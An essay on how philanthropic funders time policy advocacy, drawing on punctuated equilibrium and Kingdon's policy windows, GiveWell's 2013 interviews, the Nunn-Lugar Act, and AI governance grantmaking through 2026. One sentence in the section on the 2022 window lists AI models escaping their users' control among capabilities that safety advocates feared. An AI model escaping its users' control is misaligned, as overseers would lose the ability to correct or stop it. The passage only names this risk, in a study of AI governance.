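This resembles punctuated equilibrium, with its long quiet periods and sudden breaks, but the essay cites neither Baumgartner and Jones nor Kingdon. Its two notes refer to a study of the women's movement and a book by Eric Patashnik on whether reforms last, so the essay alone doesn't show that the theory influenced it.

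In a later Firetail interview, *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. The spin mostly decides the result, but advocates need a bullet in the gun when their moment comes. The numbers are not an estimate, but they show why spreading bets matters. With one loaded chamber, the chance of a hit within ten years is about one in six. A funder backing ten independent issues with those odds would have an 84% chance of at least one hit. A funder who cares about only one issue can't get that protection, because the organisations and proposals it could spread money among all depend on largely the same spin.

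In their essay, Teles and Schmitt say that money spent on an issue where nothing has happened for a long time may still have been well spent. That is true, but it makes grants hard to judge, because a useless institute and a well-prepared one can look much the same during those years. They want grant officers to stay close enough to politics to learn whom policymakers trust, though they admit that every advocate has reason to exaggerate. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the same magazine, proposed a more structured aid to expert judgement, in which funders score nine conditions, including favourable timing.

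### GiveWell's interviews

GiveWell was known for recommending charities with measurable results, but in 2013 GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky did not expect to find proven, repeatable ways of influencing policy, because people who advocate a change usually face opponents. He relied instead on conversations and recommended reading. The journalist Dylan Matthews had suggested *Lobbying and Policy Change*, and several people referred Karnofsky to Steven Teles, with whom he talked for about seven hours.

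In GiveWell's *A conversation with Frank Baumgartner on 05/03/13* (2013), Baumgartner summarises the theory he co-authored: once a settled arrangement of political power starts to weaken, the weakening builds on itself and produces "very dramatic but rare policy reversals". The tobacco and nuclear power lobbies had both seemed unbeatable. He thought that a policy about to change usually attracts a lot of attention first, but not always. He did not offer a way to forecast how close a given policy is to changing, but said it would be interesting to develop a model of this.

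On resources, Baumgartner cited Mark Smith, who had tracked the US Chamber of Commerce's top legislative priorities from the Second World War to 2005 and found that the Chamber won about half the time. Baumgartner knew of no systematic study of how often philanthropists succeed. He mostly suggested changing how the public sees an issue, through conferences, influential papers or television. The notes contain little on building organisations over many years.

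According to GiveWell's *Two conversations with Mark Schmitt on May 22 and June 14, 2013* (2013), Soros's foundations spent $45 million helping legal immigrants become citizens after Congress cut their benefits in 1996. They also spent $5 million on advocacy, and Congress reversed the cuts two years later. Schmitt thought there was less room for such targeted campaigns by 2013. He thought $50,000 a year could still make a difference where advocates were already well organised, but changing how a whole field worked would take far more, perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year for climate change. He also warned that a dominant funder has trouble seeing its own mistakes because others are less likely to point them out.

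Same-sex marriage was Schmitt's leading example of long-term capacity. Donors had supported national and state groups, lawsuits and media projects for years. Yet much of the movement had thought the California case then before the Supreme Court came too early. Schmitt now believed they had been wrong, an example of how people who had prepared for a window could still fail to recognise it.

Steven Teles made the fullest case for capacity in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013). He said that influence over policy is "not hydraulic", meaning that more pressure does not produce proportionally more change. He favoured funding institutions over projects, because political tactics stop working once opponents learn to counter them, and an organisation with its own money can change tactics. He thought funders who stay in a field for years also get more honest information,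 since the people they deal with expect to meet them again. He advised them to keep giving after a bill passes, to help the reform last. Drawing on *Lobbying and Policy Change*, he said that lobbying matters most when one side has mobilised and the other barely exists, and that paying even one skilled person to turn up can then have a large effect.

Some of his other remarks are harder to reconcile with long preparation. He thought foundations generally do better when they support something that already has momentum. On prison reform, he feared that a badly run experiment would discredit the whole idea, and said "there might only be one chance to do this right". That resembles the fifth premise, but here the reason is that the reformers' own visible failure would close later windows, which is an argument for moving carefully.

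Teles also recommended *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. According to GiveWell's notes, he said that the accident at Three Mile Island ruined the nuclear industry's image. In the book's account, though, the nuclear policy monopoly had collapsed before the accident. The retelling reduced a long decline to a single event, and a funder could remember the case the same way.

### An immigration bill that did not pass

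Teles expected Congress to pass an immigration bill within a year or two, and thought it would then probably have little desire to legislate on immigration again for about a decade. He therefore advised against spending a lot on lobbying for legislation, and suggested funding people to contest how agencies and courts applied the new law. Schmitt also saw little use in more money for the bill, because it was already in the "end game".

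Fifteen days after the conversation with Teles, the Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 32. House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2015. Teles was therefore wrong that the bill would become law, and his prediction that its success would use up Congress's interest in the issue could not be fairly tested. Congress did go another decade without passing a comprehensive immigration law, but only after this bill had failed.

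His practical advice held up better than the prediction behind it, because lawyers hired to interpret the expected law would have had plenty of work even though it didn't pass. With Congress deadlocked, presidents made immigration policy through executive action and their opponents challenged it in court. In November 2014, for instance, Barack Obama announced a programme to protect millions of unauthorised immigrants from deportation, and Texas and other states persuaded the courts to block it.

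Teles had said that he knew less about immigration than about other subjects, so his wrong prediction doesn't count much against him. But this window was relatively easy to forecast, because the bill already existed, it had broad support in the Senate, and the prediction covered only a year or two. Forecasts of windows for laws that nobody has drafted are likely to be less accurate.

### Capacity for a decade, and two alternatives

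By November, Karnofsky held the provisional view that a funder with a long-term strategy asks "Can I strengthen the groups that share my general perspective?" rather than "Is the change I want feasible?" Feasibility can change without warning, and a capable group may find useful work that nobody foresaw, such as improving a clause or stopping a bad bill. He took from Baumgartner the point that a side with far fewer resources can still win, so he did not see strong opponents as a reason to avoid an issue. He thought a better reason was that the funder's own side already had plenty of money.

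Karnofsky thought this view had "much to recommend it", but he had two reservations. One was that GiveWell had not checked the case studies behind it. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he had looked for research comparing many philanthropic attempts to change policy and concluded that he would not find any.

The individual cases were hard to interpret too. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began a programme against smoking in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year on it by 1993, but there was little progress toward its goals until after 1996. It eventually spent about $700 million. The foundation's evaluation estimated that the programme reduced the number of smokers by between 5.3 million and 14.2 million. A reduction of 10 million would mean a cost of $70 per smoker, which is cheap if the programme deserves the credit. But the states were suing the tobacco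 companies in the same years, and Karnofsky did not claim to know how much credit the foundation should get.

His other reservation was that a funder planning so far ahead might strengthen groups that agree with it today but disagree with it by the time they have influence, harming its own goals. This risk grows the longer the funder waits and, unlike the risk that no window opens, gets worse if a group it funded succeeds.

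Another weakness in the evidence was that the advisers were not independent of each other, so their agreement counts for less. Teles and Schmitt had written the essay together, Baumgartner cited Teles's book as a good case study of philanthropic influence, and Teles told GiveWell to read or talk to Baumgartner. Karnofsky did say he was still looking for other perspectives.

Karnofsky set out two alternatives to long-term capacity building. A funder could look for issues where change already seemed imminent and try to influence its form. One person he consulted named drug policy, criminal justice and National Security Agency surveillance, and thought that existing policy in all three looked untenable. Or a funder could pick issues mainly for their chance of concrete results within a few years, even if they were not the most important. The Pew Charitable Trusts seemed to do something like this,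 expecting tangible results in about five years. Karnofsky left open whether the larger effects of capacity building made up for its greater uncertainty.

Funders who back change that has already begun don't have to predict when it will start, but they still have to judge whether it will go through. Two of his own advisers had thought the immigration bill was imminent.

### Low weight on tractability, with an exception

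Karnofsky chose more than one of these strategies. In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, he grouped causes by what made them stand out. "Ambitious longshots" were important enough to consider even if their prospects looked poor. "Green fields" had hardly anyone working on them. "Windows of opportunity" were unusually likely to see change over the next several years, and possibly for longer.

A bill before Congress was not enough to put a cause in the last group. Karnofsky thought GiveWell should not pay much attention to current news and debates, because it meant to commit to causes for several years. Labour mobility, which meant letting more people move from poorer to richer countries, was among the longshots even though immigration was a prominent political issue.

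Criminal justice was Karnofsky's best example of a window. Incarceration was at historically high levels while crime was falling, states were short of money, and a growing number of conservatives wanted fewer people in prison. In Kingdon's terms, indicators had changed in the problem stream and alliances in the politics stream. A cause can also have an open window when it is too late for a new donor to make much difference. Same-sex marriage was changing quickly, but people told Karnofsky that it was "in the endgame" and that another large funder would add little.

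The policy windows Karnofsky describes last for years, long enough to build an organisation and use it. Congress passed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences, in December 2018, five years after his inquiry. Slow changes in prisons, budgets and party opinion were a better guide to criminal justice reform than the progress of a single bill had been to immigration reform, though one law doesn't prove that his method was good.

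The later *U.S. Policy* page kept this arrangement. Open Philanthropy promised "durable commitments" to causes and was wary of giving tractability much weight. It made an exception where "broad and robust dynamics" favoured change, again naming criminal justice. It also chose farm animal welfare, macroeconomic policy, immigration and land use. Immigration offered fewer openings because only the federal government could act, but the possible benefits to migrants were very large. Open Philanthropy was willing to wait for openings in some causes while using a visible opportunity in another, which is easier for a funder with five causes than for a funder with one.

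### Which theory reached the funder

Punctuated equilibrium had a documented influence on this funder's general policy giving. Baumgartner explained the theory to Karnofsky in person, and the November post cites him in support of long-term capacity building. By then, Karnofsky (2013) had already called Baumgartner's *Lobbying and Policy Change* the most helpful book on lobbying he had read so far, in *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*. He also drew on the book to argue that the difficulty of changing existing policy can block important reforms, one of the imbalances he thought philanthropy could help correct. But the theory only supported the strategy, which came from Teles and Schmitt.

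There is no record of Kingdon's ideas reaching Karnofsky. Kingdon does not appear in Karnofsky's list of the people he consulted and the works he read, in the notes of the conversations with Baumgartner, Schmitt and Teles, or in the November post. Stachowiak's briefs, which would have been an easy introduction to Kingdon, are not on the list either. Karnofsky's heading "Windows of opportunity" resembles Kingdon's term, but the phrase was too common to be evidence of influence. Kingdon's ideas may well have come up in seven hours with a political scientist, but GiveWell's published notes do not mention them.

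## 2015 to 2021: AI risk funders build capacity before politicians ask for it

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started funding work on AI risk in 2015, two years after Karnofsky's inquiry into policy giving. Not many other philanthropists were interested, and Berger and Oehlsen recall that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome. So the organisation paid for academic research, new institutions and programmes to bring talented people into the field. It gave grantees a lot of freedom, and many of them disagreed about what the risks were and what to do about them.

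Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, set out the reasoning in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He used "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws, politics and institutions that shape how AI affects society, including those inside companies.

### Thirty-seven grants

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and guessed what share of each went to that purpose. Some of the grants mainly supported other work, such as technical research or general career advice.

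| Year | Grants | More than 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 37 | 22 |

The table counts grants rather than dollars, so it makes 2019 look less active than it was. One of that year's two grants was $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Muehlhauser said that spending varied a lot from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and especially on which opportunities they found. He did not link the jump in 2020 to any political event.

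He described four kinds of work:

- research on how AI may develop and which policies would improve the outcome, for example at GovAI, a group at Oxford University
- research and advocacy for the few aims that Open Philanthropy had already come to favour, such as better ways to check that an advanced AI system is reliable
- scholarships, career advice and other help for people entering the field
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank

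Nearly all of the work on this list is capacity building, and none of it looks like a campaign for a particular bill. Open Philanthropy funded the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and in 2020 it funded GovAI, the group he had founded at Oxford. This sequence of grants is close to what Teles and Schmitt meant by evaluating advocates.

Some of the people soon moved into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House staff in March 2021. Funders hope capacity building will lead to appointments like this, although his appointment doesn't show that any policy changed as a result.

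### Not knowing which policies would help

Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether a policy would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or might leave too little time to work out safeguards. He had encountered more of this uncertainty in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend.

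He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

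The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected benefit is only half that of the first. Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that would probably fail, an approach it called "hits-based giving". That approach works less well when a failure can leave the world worse off. If the second grant's chance of great harm were 40%, the same as its chance of great good, its expected benefit would be zero.

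With the same numbers, a funder might have reason to pay for research first. Suppose a study could show whether the second grant would do harm. If so, the funder would cancel the grant, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. The study would therefore be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself, if the answer came before the funder had to decide.

This argument for capacity building doesn't depend on policy windows. Even if Congress changed AI policy slightly every year, on a predictable schedule, a funder who didn't know which changes to ask for would still have good reason to pay for research and training. The 37 grants are therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy believed that policy changes in rare bursts.

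Sign uncertainty also complicates the funders' third premise, that whatever is ready shapes what governments adopt. If governments in a hurry are likely to pass a bill that is already written, they are likely to pass a mistaken one too, and new institutions may defend the mistake for decades. Experts are a safer investment because they can change their minds. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations about their effects were still changing so much. If Congress had suddenly wanted a law on catastrophic AI risk in 2020, Open Philanthropy's grantees could have offered advice and contacts, but Open Philanthropy had few policies it was confident enough to promote.

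Building capacity can also do harm. A trained expert may persuade a government to adopt a bad rule, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI supported an organisation that was trying to build very advanced AI. Muehlhauser was somewhat unsure whether even the governance work he most admired did more good than harm.

### Soviet nuclear weapons and the Nunn-Lugar Act

Muehlhauser opened with a case in which foundation-funded experts were ready at the right moment. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had funded a study by Ashton Carter of Harvard and others on what might happen to the weapons. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Within weeks Congress agreed to pay for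 securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review of histories and memoirs on Open Philanthropy's website, traces the foundations' work back to 1983, when Carnegie began a programme on avoiding nuclear war. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million. Foundations also paid for meetings between American and Soviet experts, and for dinners and week-long seminars that brought together researchers and members of Congress. By 1991, Carter and Stanford's William Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie events.

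Carnegie had set up its programme to prevent a war between two superpowers, but in 1991 the danger was that one of them would be too weak to guard its weapons. The experts could switch to the new problem, whereas a bill from 1983 would have been of little use.

#### The three streams in 1991

Soskis describes the case in enough detail to apply Kingdon's theory to it. The focusing event in the problem stream was the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. It reinforced a worry Nunn already had, which is how Kingdon thought disasters usually reach the agenda. Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly afterwards and came away convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons under control.

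In the policy stream, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings had developed the idea of "cooperative security", under which the two countries would jointly secure and reduce their arsenals. The senators' staff were working on a similar plan of their own.

The politics stream was the obstacle. Nunn and Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, had proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with the weapons. The White House gave it little support, many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

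Six days later David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter, Perry and John Steinbruner of Brookings to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' aides. On 21 November he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. Nunn and Lugar now argued that the money was an investment in American security rather than aid, and they attached their proposal to an unrelated bill, much as Domenici had with the barge tax. The Senate passed the proposal on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, just before Congress adjourned for the year.

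Hamburg, Carter and the two senators were all policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they coupled the streams in less than two weeks. Their success shows that a policy window can stay open after a failed attempt, since the Senate passed one proposal only 12 days after another was withdrawn.

#### How much the study mattered

Accounts differ on how much credit the foundations deserve. According to a Commonwealth Club account, a Harvard and Stanford team, with money mainly from Carnegie, conceived the whole approach. Soskis is more cautious, because Nunn and Lugar were both considering similar legislation before they saw the study. He thinks Nunn might have got such a bill through Congress without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

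Carter's briefings were not the only thing that changed in the 12 days between the first proposal's failure and the second's success, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the briefings. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and the new proposal concentrated on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials and researchers had also come to Washington to ask for help. In a dissertation that Soskis drew on, Sara Kutchesfahani concluded that these visitors did more than anyone else to convince the key senators that the situation was urgent.

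Soskis did not settle how much of the study went into the bill, or whether the researchers would have done the work anyway with university support. He also could not find a detailed account of what the earlier decade of grants had achieved, the part of the story that matters most for capacity building.

The best-supported conclusion is that the foundations made Congress act sooner. That could have been very valuable, because without a bill in November 1991, Congress would probably not have acted before 1992, and the Soviet Union dissolved in the last week of December.

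The case is stronger evidence for early funding than gabsherm's examples of prepared proposals. In those examples, the winning text came through relationships inside government, whereas here foundations had paid for many of the relationships as well as the research. The investment also remained useful after the window closed, because Carter became the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the programme and Perry became secretary of defense. Still, this is one case, which Muehlhauser picked because it had gone well, and it doesn't show how many similar programmes prepared for a moment that never came.

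In a footnote, Muehlhauser said he was using the case only as an example of technology governance greatly reducing a catastrophic risk, not to suggest that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. He didn't draw a lesson about timing from it or mention Kingdon or policy windows.

None of the reasons Muehlhauser gave for these AI grants mentions Karnofsky's conversation with Baumgartner, so the link between the grants and the theories is only a resemblance.

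### Kingdon's theory reaches AI risk

Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, who had no grant, were the first people in this account to apply the theory explicitly to AI risk. Perry was an independent researcher in California, and Uuk belonged to Effective Altruism Estonia, a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019), they complained that researchers had proposed many policies for AI risk without asking how governments make policy, and they wanted a new field of research to fill the gap. They took the three streams from a 2007 chapter by Nikolaos Zahariadis, a political scientist who later wrote about the theory with Cairney.

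In the problem stream, they suggested that advocates could track indicators such as the pace of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. Their example of a focusing event was the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. They called it a "Sputnik moment" that had attracted particular attention in China. They also wondered whether advocates could use a list of past AI failures to draw attention to the risks, or whether this would backfire by stigmatising AI too early or encouraging ineffective policies.

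Perry and Uuk thought an issue needs a focusing event before the public or specialist communities will discuss it. Kingdon made the weaker claim that indicators and feedback could also prompt discussion. An AI risk funder who accepts the stronger claim may conclude that nothing can happen until there is an accident.

For the politics stream, Perry and Uuk advised matching the proposal to the government in power. A nationalist administration is unlikely to want a larger role for the United Nations, but it might agree with one other country on ways to prevent accidents. Advocates also have to consider whether the next administration will reverse the policies they win.

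Perry and Uuk were fairly pessimistic about the policy stream. Most proposals fail Kingdon's survival tests, and AI risk had the further disadvantage of seeming remote, abstract and uncertain, so few outside groups had a reason to organise around it. Perry and Uuk suggested that advocates might work on nearer-term AI issues first, to build the reputation and contacts they would need later. This advice to build capacity draws on Kingdon's theory, in which entrepreneurs can couple the streams only if policymakers will listen to them.

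#### "How many policy windows will there be?"

Perry and Uuk reasoned that if only governments can solve some problems, such as an arms race, the solutions have to wait for a policy window. So they asked how many windows AI safety advocates would get, but gave no estimate and said only that windows open "every once in a while" and are often fragile. They used Bill Clinton's failed health plan as an example of how a window closes.

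Perry and Uuk's early attempt to apply Kingdon to AI risk left open the fifth premise, that only one window will count. The answer depends partly on what opens a window, and they are not quite consistent with Kingdon on this. They write at one point that policy entrepreneurs open a window by coupling the streams. For Kingdon, a change in the problem or politics stream usually opens it, and entrepreneurs then try to use it. If Perry and Uuk are right, a funder who pays for more capable advocates can expect more windows. In Kingdon's account, the same money mostly helps advocates make better use of windows that open anyway.

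They left punctuated equilibrium and several other theories to future research, so they left out lasting institutions, the main theoretical reason to think the first window might matter more than later ones.

Perry and Uuk, who were concerned about AI risk, explicitly applied Kingdon's theory in their article, but this is not an example of a funder citing him. They declared that they had received no external funding, and nothing in the article indicates that a funder had requested or used their analysis.

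### Waiting for windows or creating them

In March 2021, *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) announced a new Geneva nonprofit that would train and advise international policymakers on global catastrophic risks. The founders posted it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and in replies to a reader's comments they discussed whether advocates have to wait for policy windows at all.

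Stauffer and Seifert planned to build capacity first because they thought a new organisation could not sustain urgent action until it had lasted long enough for established ones to trust it. They expected most of their impact to come 5 to 20 years later. One possible milestone they named was the reassessment of the UN's 2030 Agenda, the kind of scheduled opening Kingdon thought advocates could plan for. They would be confident about rushing to use a sudden large window, such as one opened by a pandemic, only if a policy was already worked out or they were working directly with the policymakers.

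Stauffer and Seifert also believed that trusted insiders could create policy windows. A reader asked whether public campaigns might create them too, citing climate change and the civil rights movement as likely examples. They replied that public pressure instead creates "windows of implementation", when politicians want to show that they are trying and often do whatever looks best at the time. Campaigns are therefore useful once a good proposal is ready, but risky before then.

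Kingdon would probably have accepted the reader's examples, since a shift in the national mood can open a window in his theory. But Stauffer and Seifert worried about what politicians would do with that window. Watney later gave a similar warning about panic and symbolic legislation, and the worry is especially relevant if advocates are as unsure about the right policy as Muehlhauser was.

To support working as insiders, they said that advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions predict whether a campaign succeeds, but the size of its budget does not. The claim about budgets broadly agrees with what Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues found about lobbying in Washington. The other claim is harder to interpret, because well-connected advocates may also be the ones who pick winnable fights.

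Stauffer and Seifert made an exception for someone with only "one shot", who might as well try public advocacy and hope it pushes policy in roughly the right direction. They thought the best option for someone with more time was probably to become a trusted insider. The expected number of windows therefore affects what kind of advocacy a funder should support and when. The reader suggested as a compromise that the community as a whole prepare for some nearby windows and some distant ones, and Stauffer and Seifert agreed.

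When the institute needed money, it used the idea of a window differently, to describe its own access. In *Update on the Simon Institute*, its staff wrote that its positioning and early achievements had given it a "rare window of opportunity" to bring concern about existential risk into international institutions. They had room for about $4 million more in funding until 2025, and the update presented funding growth as the condition for success.

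According to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, by July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders interested in humanity's long-term future. The institute's founders talked about policy entrepreneurs and studied research on public policy, but a grantee's vocabulary doesn't show why a funder gave the money. Without a record of the funders' reasoning, this link is also only a resemblance.

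The institute has since narrowed its work to AI governance, according to a later version of the EA Forum page. Contacts with diplomats and civil servants are useful for many kinds of risk, which helps a funder who can't predict which risk governments will take up first.

### The AI agenda in Washington before ChatGPT

While these organisations were preparing, the US government was already paying serious attention to AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had selected as important to its AI strategy. Schiff recorded the problems, solutions and focusing events in each paragraph, across about 2,300 pages, and concluded that officials were in the middle of setting the agenda for AI. The newest of these documents came out nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

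Officials were mostly interested in what AI could do for the country. Schiff found that innovation was the leading theme in 40 of the documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The most common "problem" was that the United States might fail to realise AI's benefits. Just over half of the proposed solutions involved cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or a better-trained workforce.

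Almost 96% of the focusing events were what Schiff calls "traditional", a category that includes technical advances, victories in games and military competition. Scandals, disasters and protests made up the rest. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, came up so rarely that Schiff left it out of the ranking of problems.

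AI was therefore on the government's agenda, but the risks that worried Open Philanthropy mostly were not. In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised a different problem and were considering measures to address it, so their interest in AI had not opened a window for work on catastrophic risk.

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect at the start of 2021, mainly to coordinate and promote AI research, and the act created a White House office for that purpose. This resembles Baumgartner and Jones's wave of enthusiasm, but only loosely, because a coordinating office has far less power than the Atomic Energy Commission had. Some of the first federal institutions for AI came from a concern with growth and competition, which matters if the first institutions have a lasting advantage.

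Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents. Schiff found that they often treated it as a way to get the public to trust and adopt AI, and that they tended to say less about it when they moved from broad aims to specific measures. Two of Schiff's possible explanations match Kingdon's survival tests. Some proposals, such as large reforms to reduce inequality, may have conflicted with American policymakers' values, and others may not have been technically ready. In 2019 the Department of Commerce reported broad agreement that AI standards should take ethics into account, but it was unclear how they should do so or whether the science was good enough.

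Schiff did all the coding for the study alone, and the documents come mostly from the executive branch, so they leave out private meetings, lobbying and most of what happened in Congress. Agencies may also be less inclined than legislators to write about scandals and public fears. Schiff did not measure when a window opened or how long it would last. Since the article came out in 2023, it can't have influenced any of the grants on Muehlhauser's list.

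Schiff thought the window for ethical concerns was "not yet closed", and that advocates who could turn their worries into concrete, workable policies might find officials willing to listen. This advice was hard for Open Philanthropy to follow because in 2020 it still didn't know which policies would do more good than harm.

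## 2022 to 2026: repeated openings and the funders' case for urgency

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months politicians who had shown little interest in catastrophic AI risk were holding hearings on it. Governments took up advanced AI several more times over the next four years, usually for a new reason and often with different officials in charge.

| Episode | Starting event | Time to the main decision | What governments adopted |
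|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission proposes the law, April 2021 | 38 months | A binding law, later amended |
| Response to ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 11 months | An American executive order and AI safety institutes, but no major law from Congress |
| California's second attempt | Governor vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | 12 months | SB 53 |
| Ban on state AI laws | House passes a budget bill containing the ban, May 2025 | 40 days | Nothing, as the Senate removed it |
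| Pre-release access | Anthropic announces its Mythos model, April 2026 | About two months | A voluntary framework under an executive order |
| Export controls | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Controls that kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days |

These intervals don't measure how long the windows lasted, since officials may have been open to proposals before the starting event or after the decision. The count is also debatable. The two American episodes of 2026 could be counted as one, and California's second attempt could be a late result of ChatGPT.

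### The response to ChatGPT

ChatGPT quickly changed the problem stream, even though it was a popular product rather than a disaster. By May 2023, well-known researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that AI posed a "risk of extinction". *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) applies Kingdon's framework and treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. The launch made politicians worry about AI, and it also made them more dependent on the companies that built it.

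The policy stream had at least one detailed proposal. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND think tank, was circulating a plan in April 2023 to license advanced AI development. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September. But specialists disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it, and other critics thought it would protect the biggest companies from competition. The idea had not been through the years of "softening up" that Kingdon thought proposals usually need.

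In the politics stream, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer took charge of the issue and invited executives and researchers to a series of closed "AI Insight Forums". *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) acknowledges that the forums did not lead to any meaningful AI legislation in 2024. President Joe Biden acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

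Leicht (a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA) says efforts to use this window lasted almost two years. Berger saw interest fading sooner, with less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers assess the risks of their most expensive models and protected employees who reported dangers. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

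Berger had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety regulation. He thought some of this was easy to explain, because a lot of money was at stake and AI had not yet caused large public harms. But he wondered whether advocates had made avoidable mistakes, since the first version of the California bill had turned some thoughtful people against them.

### Fellows in Congress

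Open Philanthropy had prepared for this opening partly by setting aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for technology fellows who would work in government and think tanks. The programme became the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico found that by October 2023 the institute was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

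The critics Politico quoted had two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in fellows writing laws on subjects that mattered to their funder, which had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

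Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the organisation, and said strict rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies the most. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it welcomed ideological diversity.

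The fellowships show that a funder can put people in the right offices before an opening, but not that doing so changes the law. Congress passed no licensing law, and the offices of Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own policy decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, so at least one fellow stayed on.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of the network, gave one of the clearest statements of the funders' fifth premise, that only one window will count. He described a feeling that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention", and he wanted Congress to use it to address AI's existing harms. But Congress was fighting over AI again less than two years later.

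### A window that opened before the danger

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press), Leicht (2024) argues that the 2022 window came at a bad time for safety advocates because most of the capabilities they feared did not yet exist. AI models could not yet help much with a large cyberattack, make biological weapons much easier to build, or escape their users' control. Advocates believed they had good evidence that such models were coming, but they had to ask for restrictions on something politicians could not yet see.

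Leicht thinks this hurt them. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities. They usually added qualifications, but busy politicians remembered the frightening part. Some came away believing that AI-designed pathogens were a more immediate threat than the evidence supported, and when later tests found limited risk, the advocates lost credibility. Regulation would also bring paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while its benefits would come later and consist of disasters that didn't happen.

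The effort also created lasting opponents. Critics of SB 1047 kept fighting after its sponsors had made substantial concessions. Leicht expected the opposition to be more effective next time, because its members now knew each other and knew which arguments worked.
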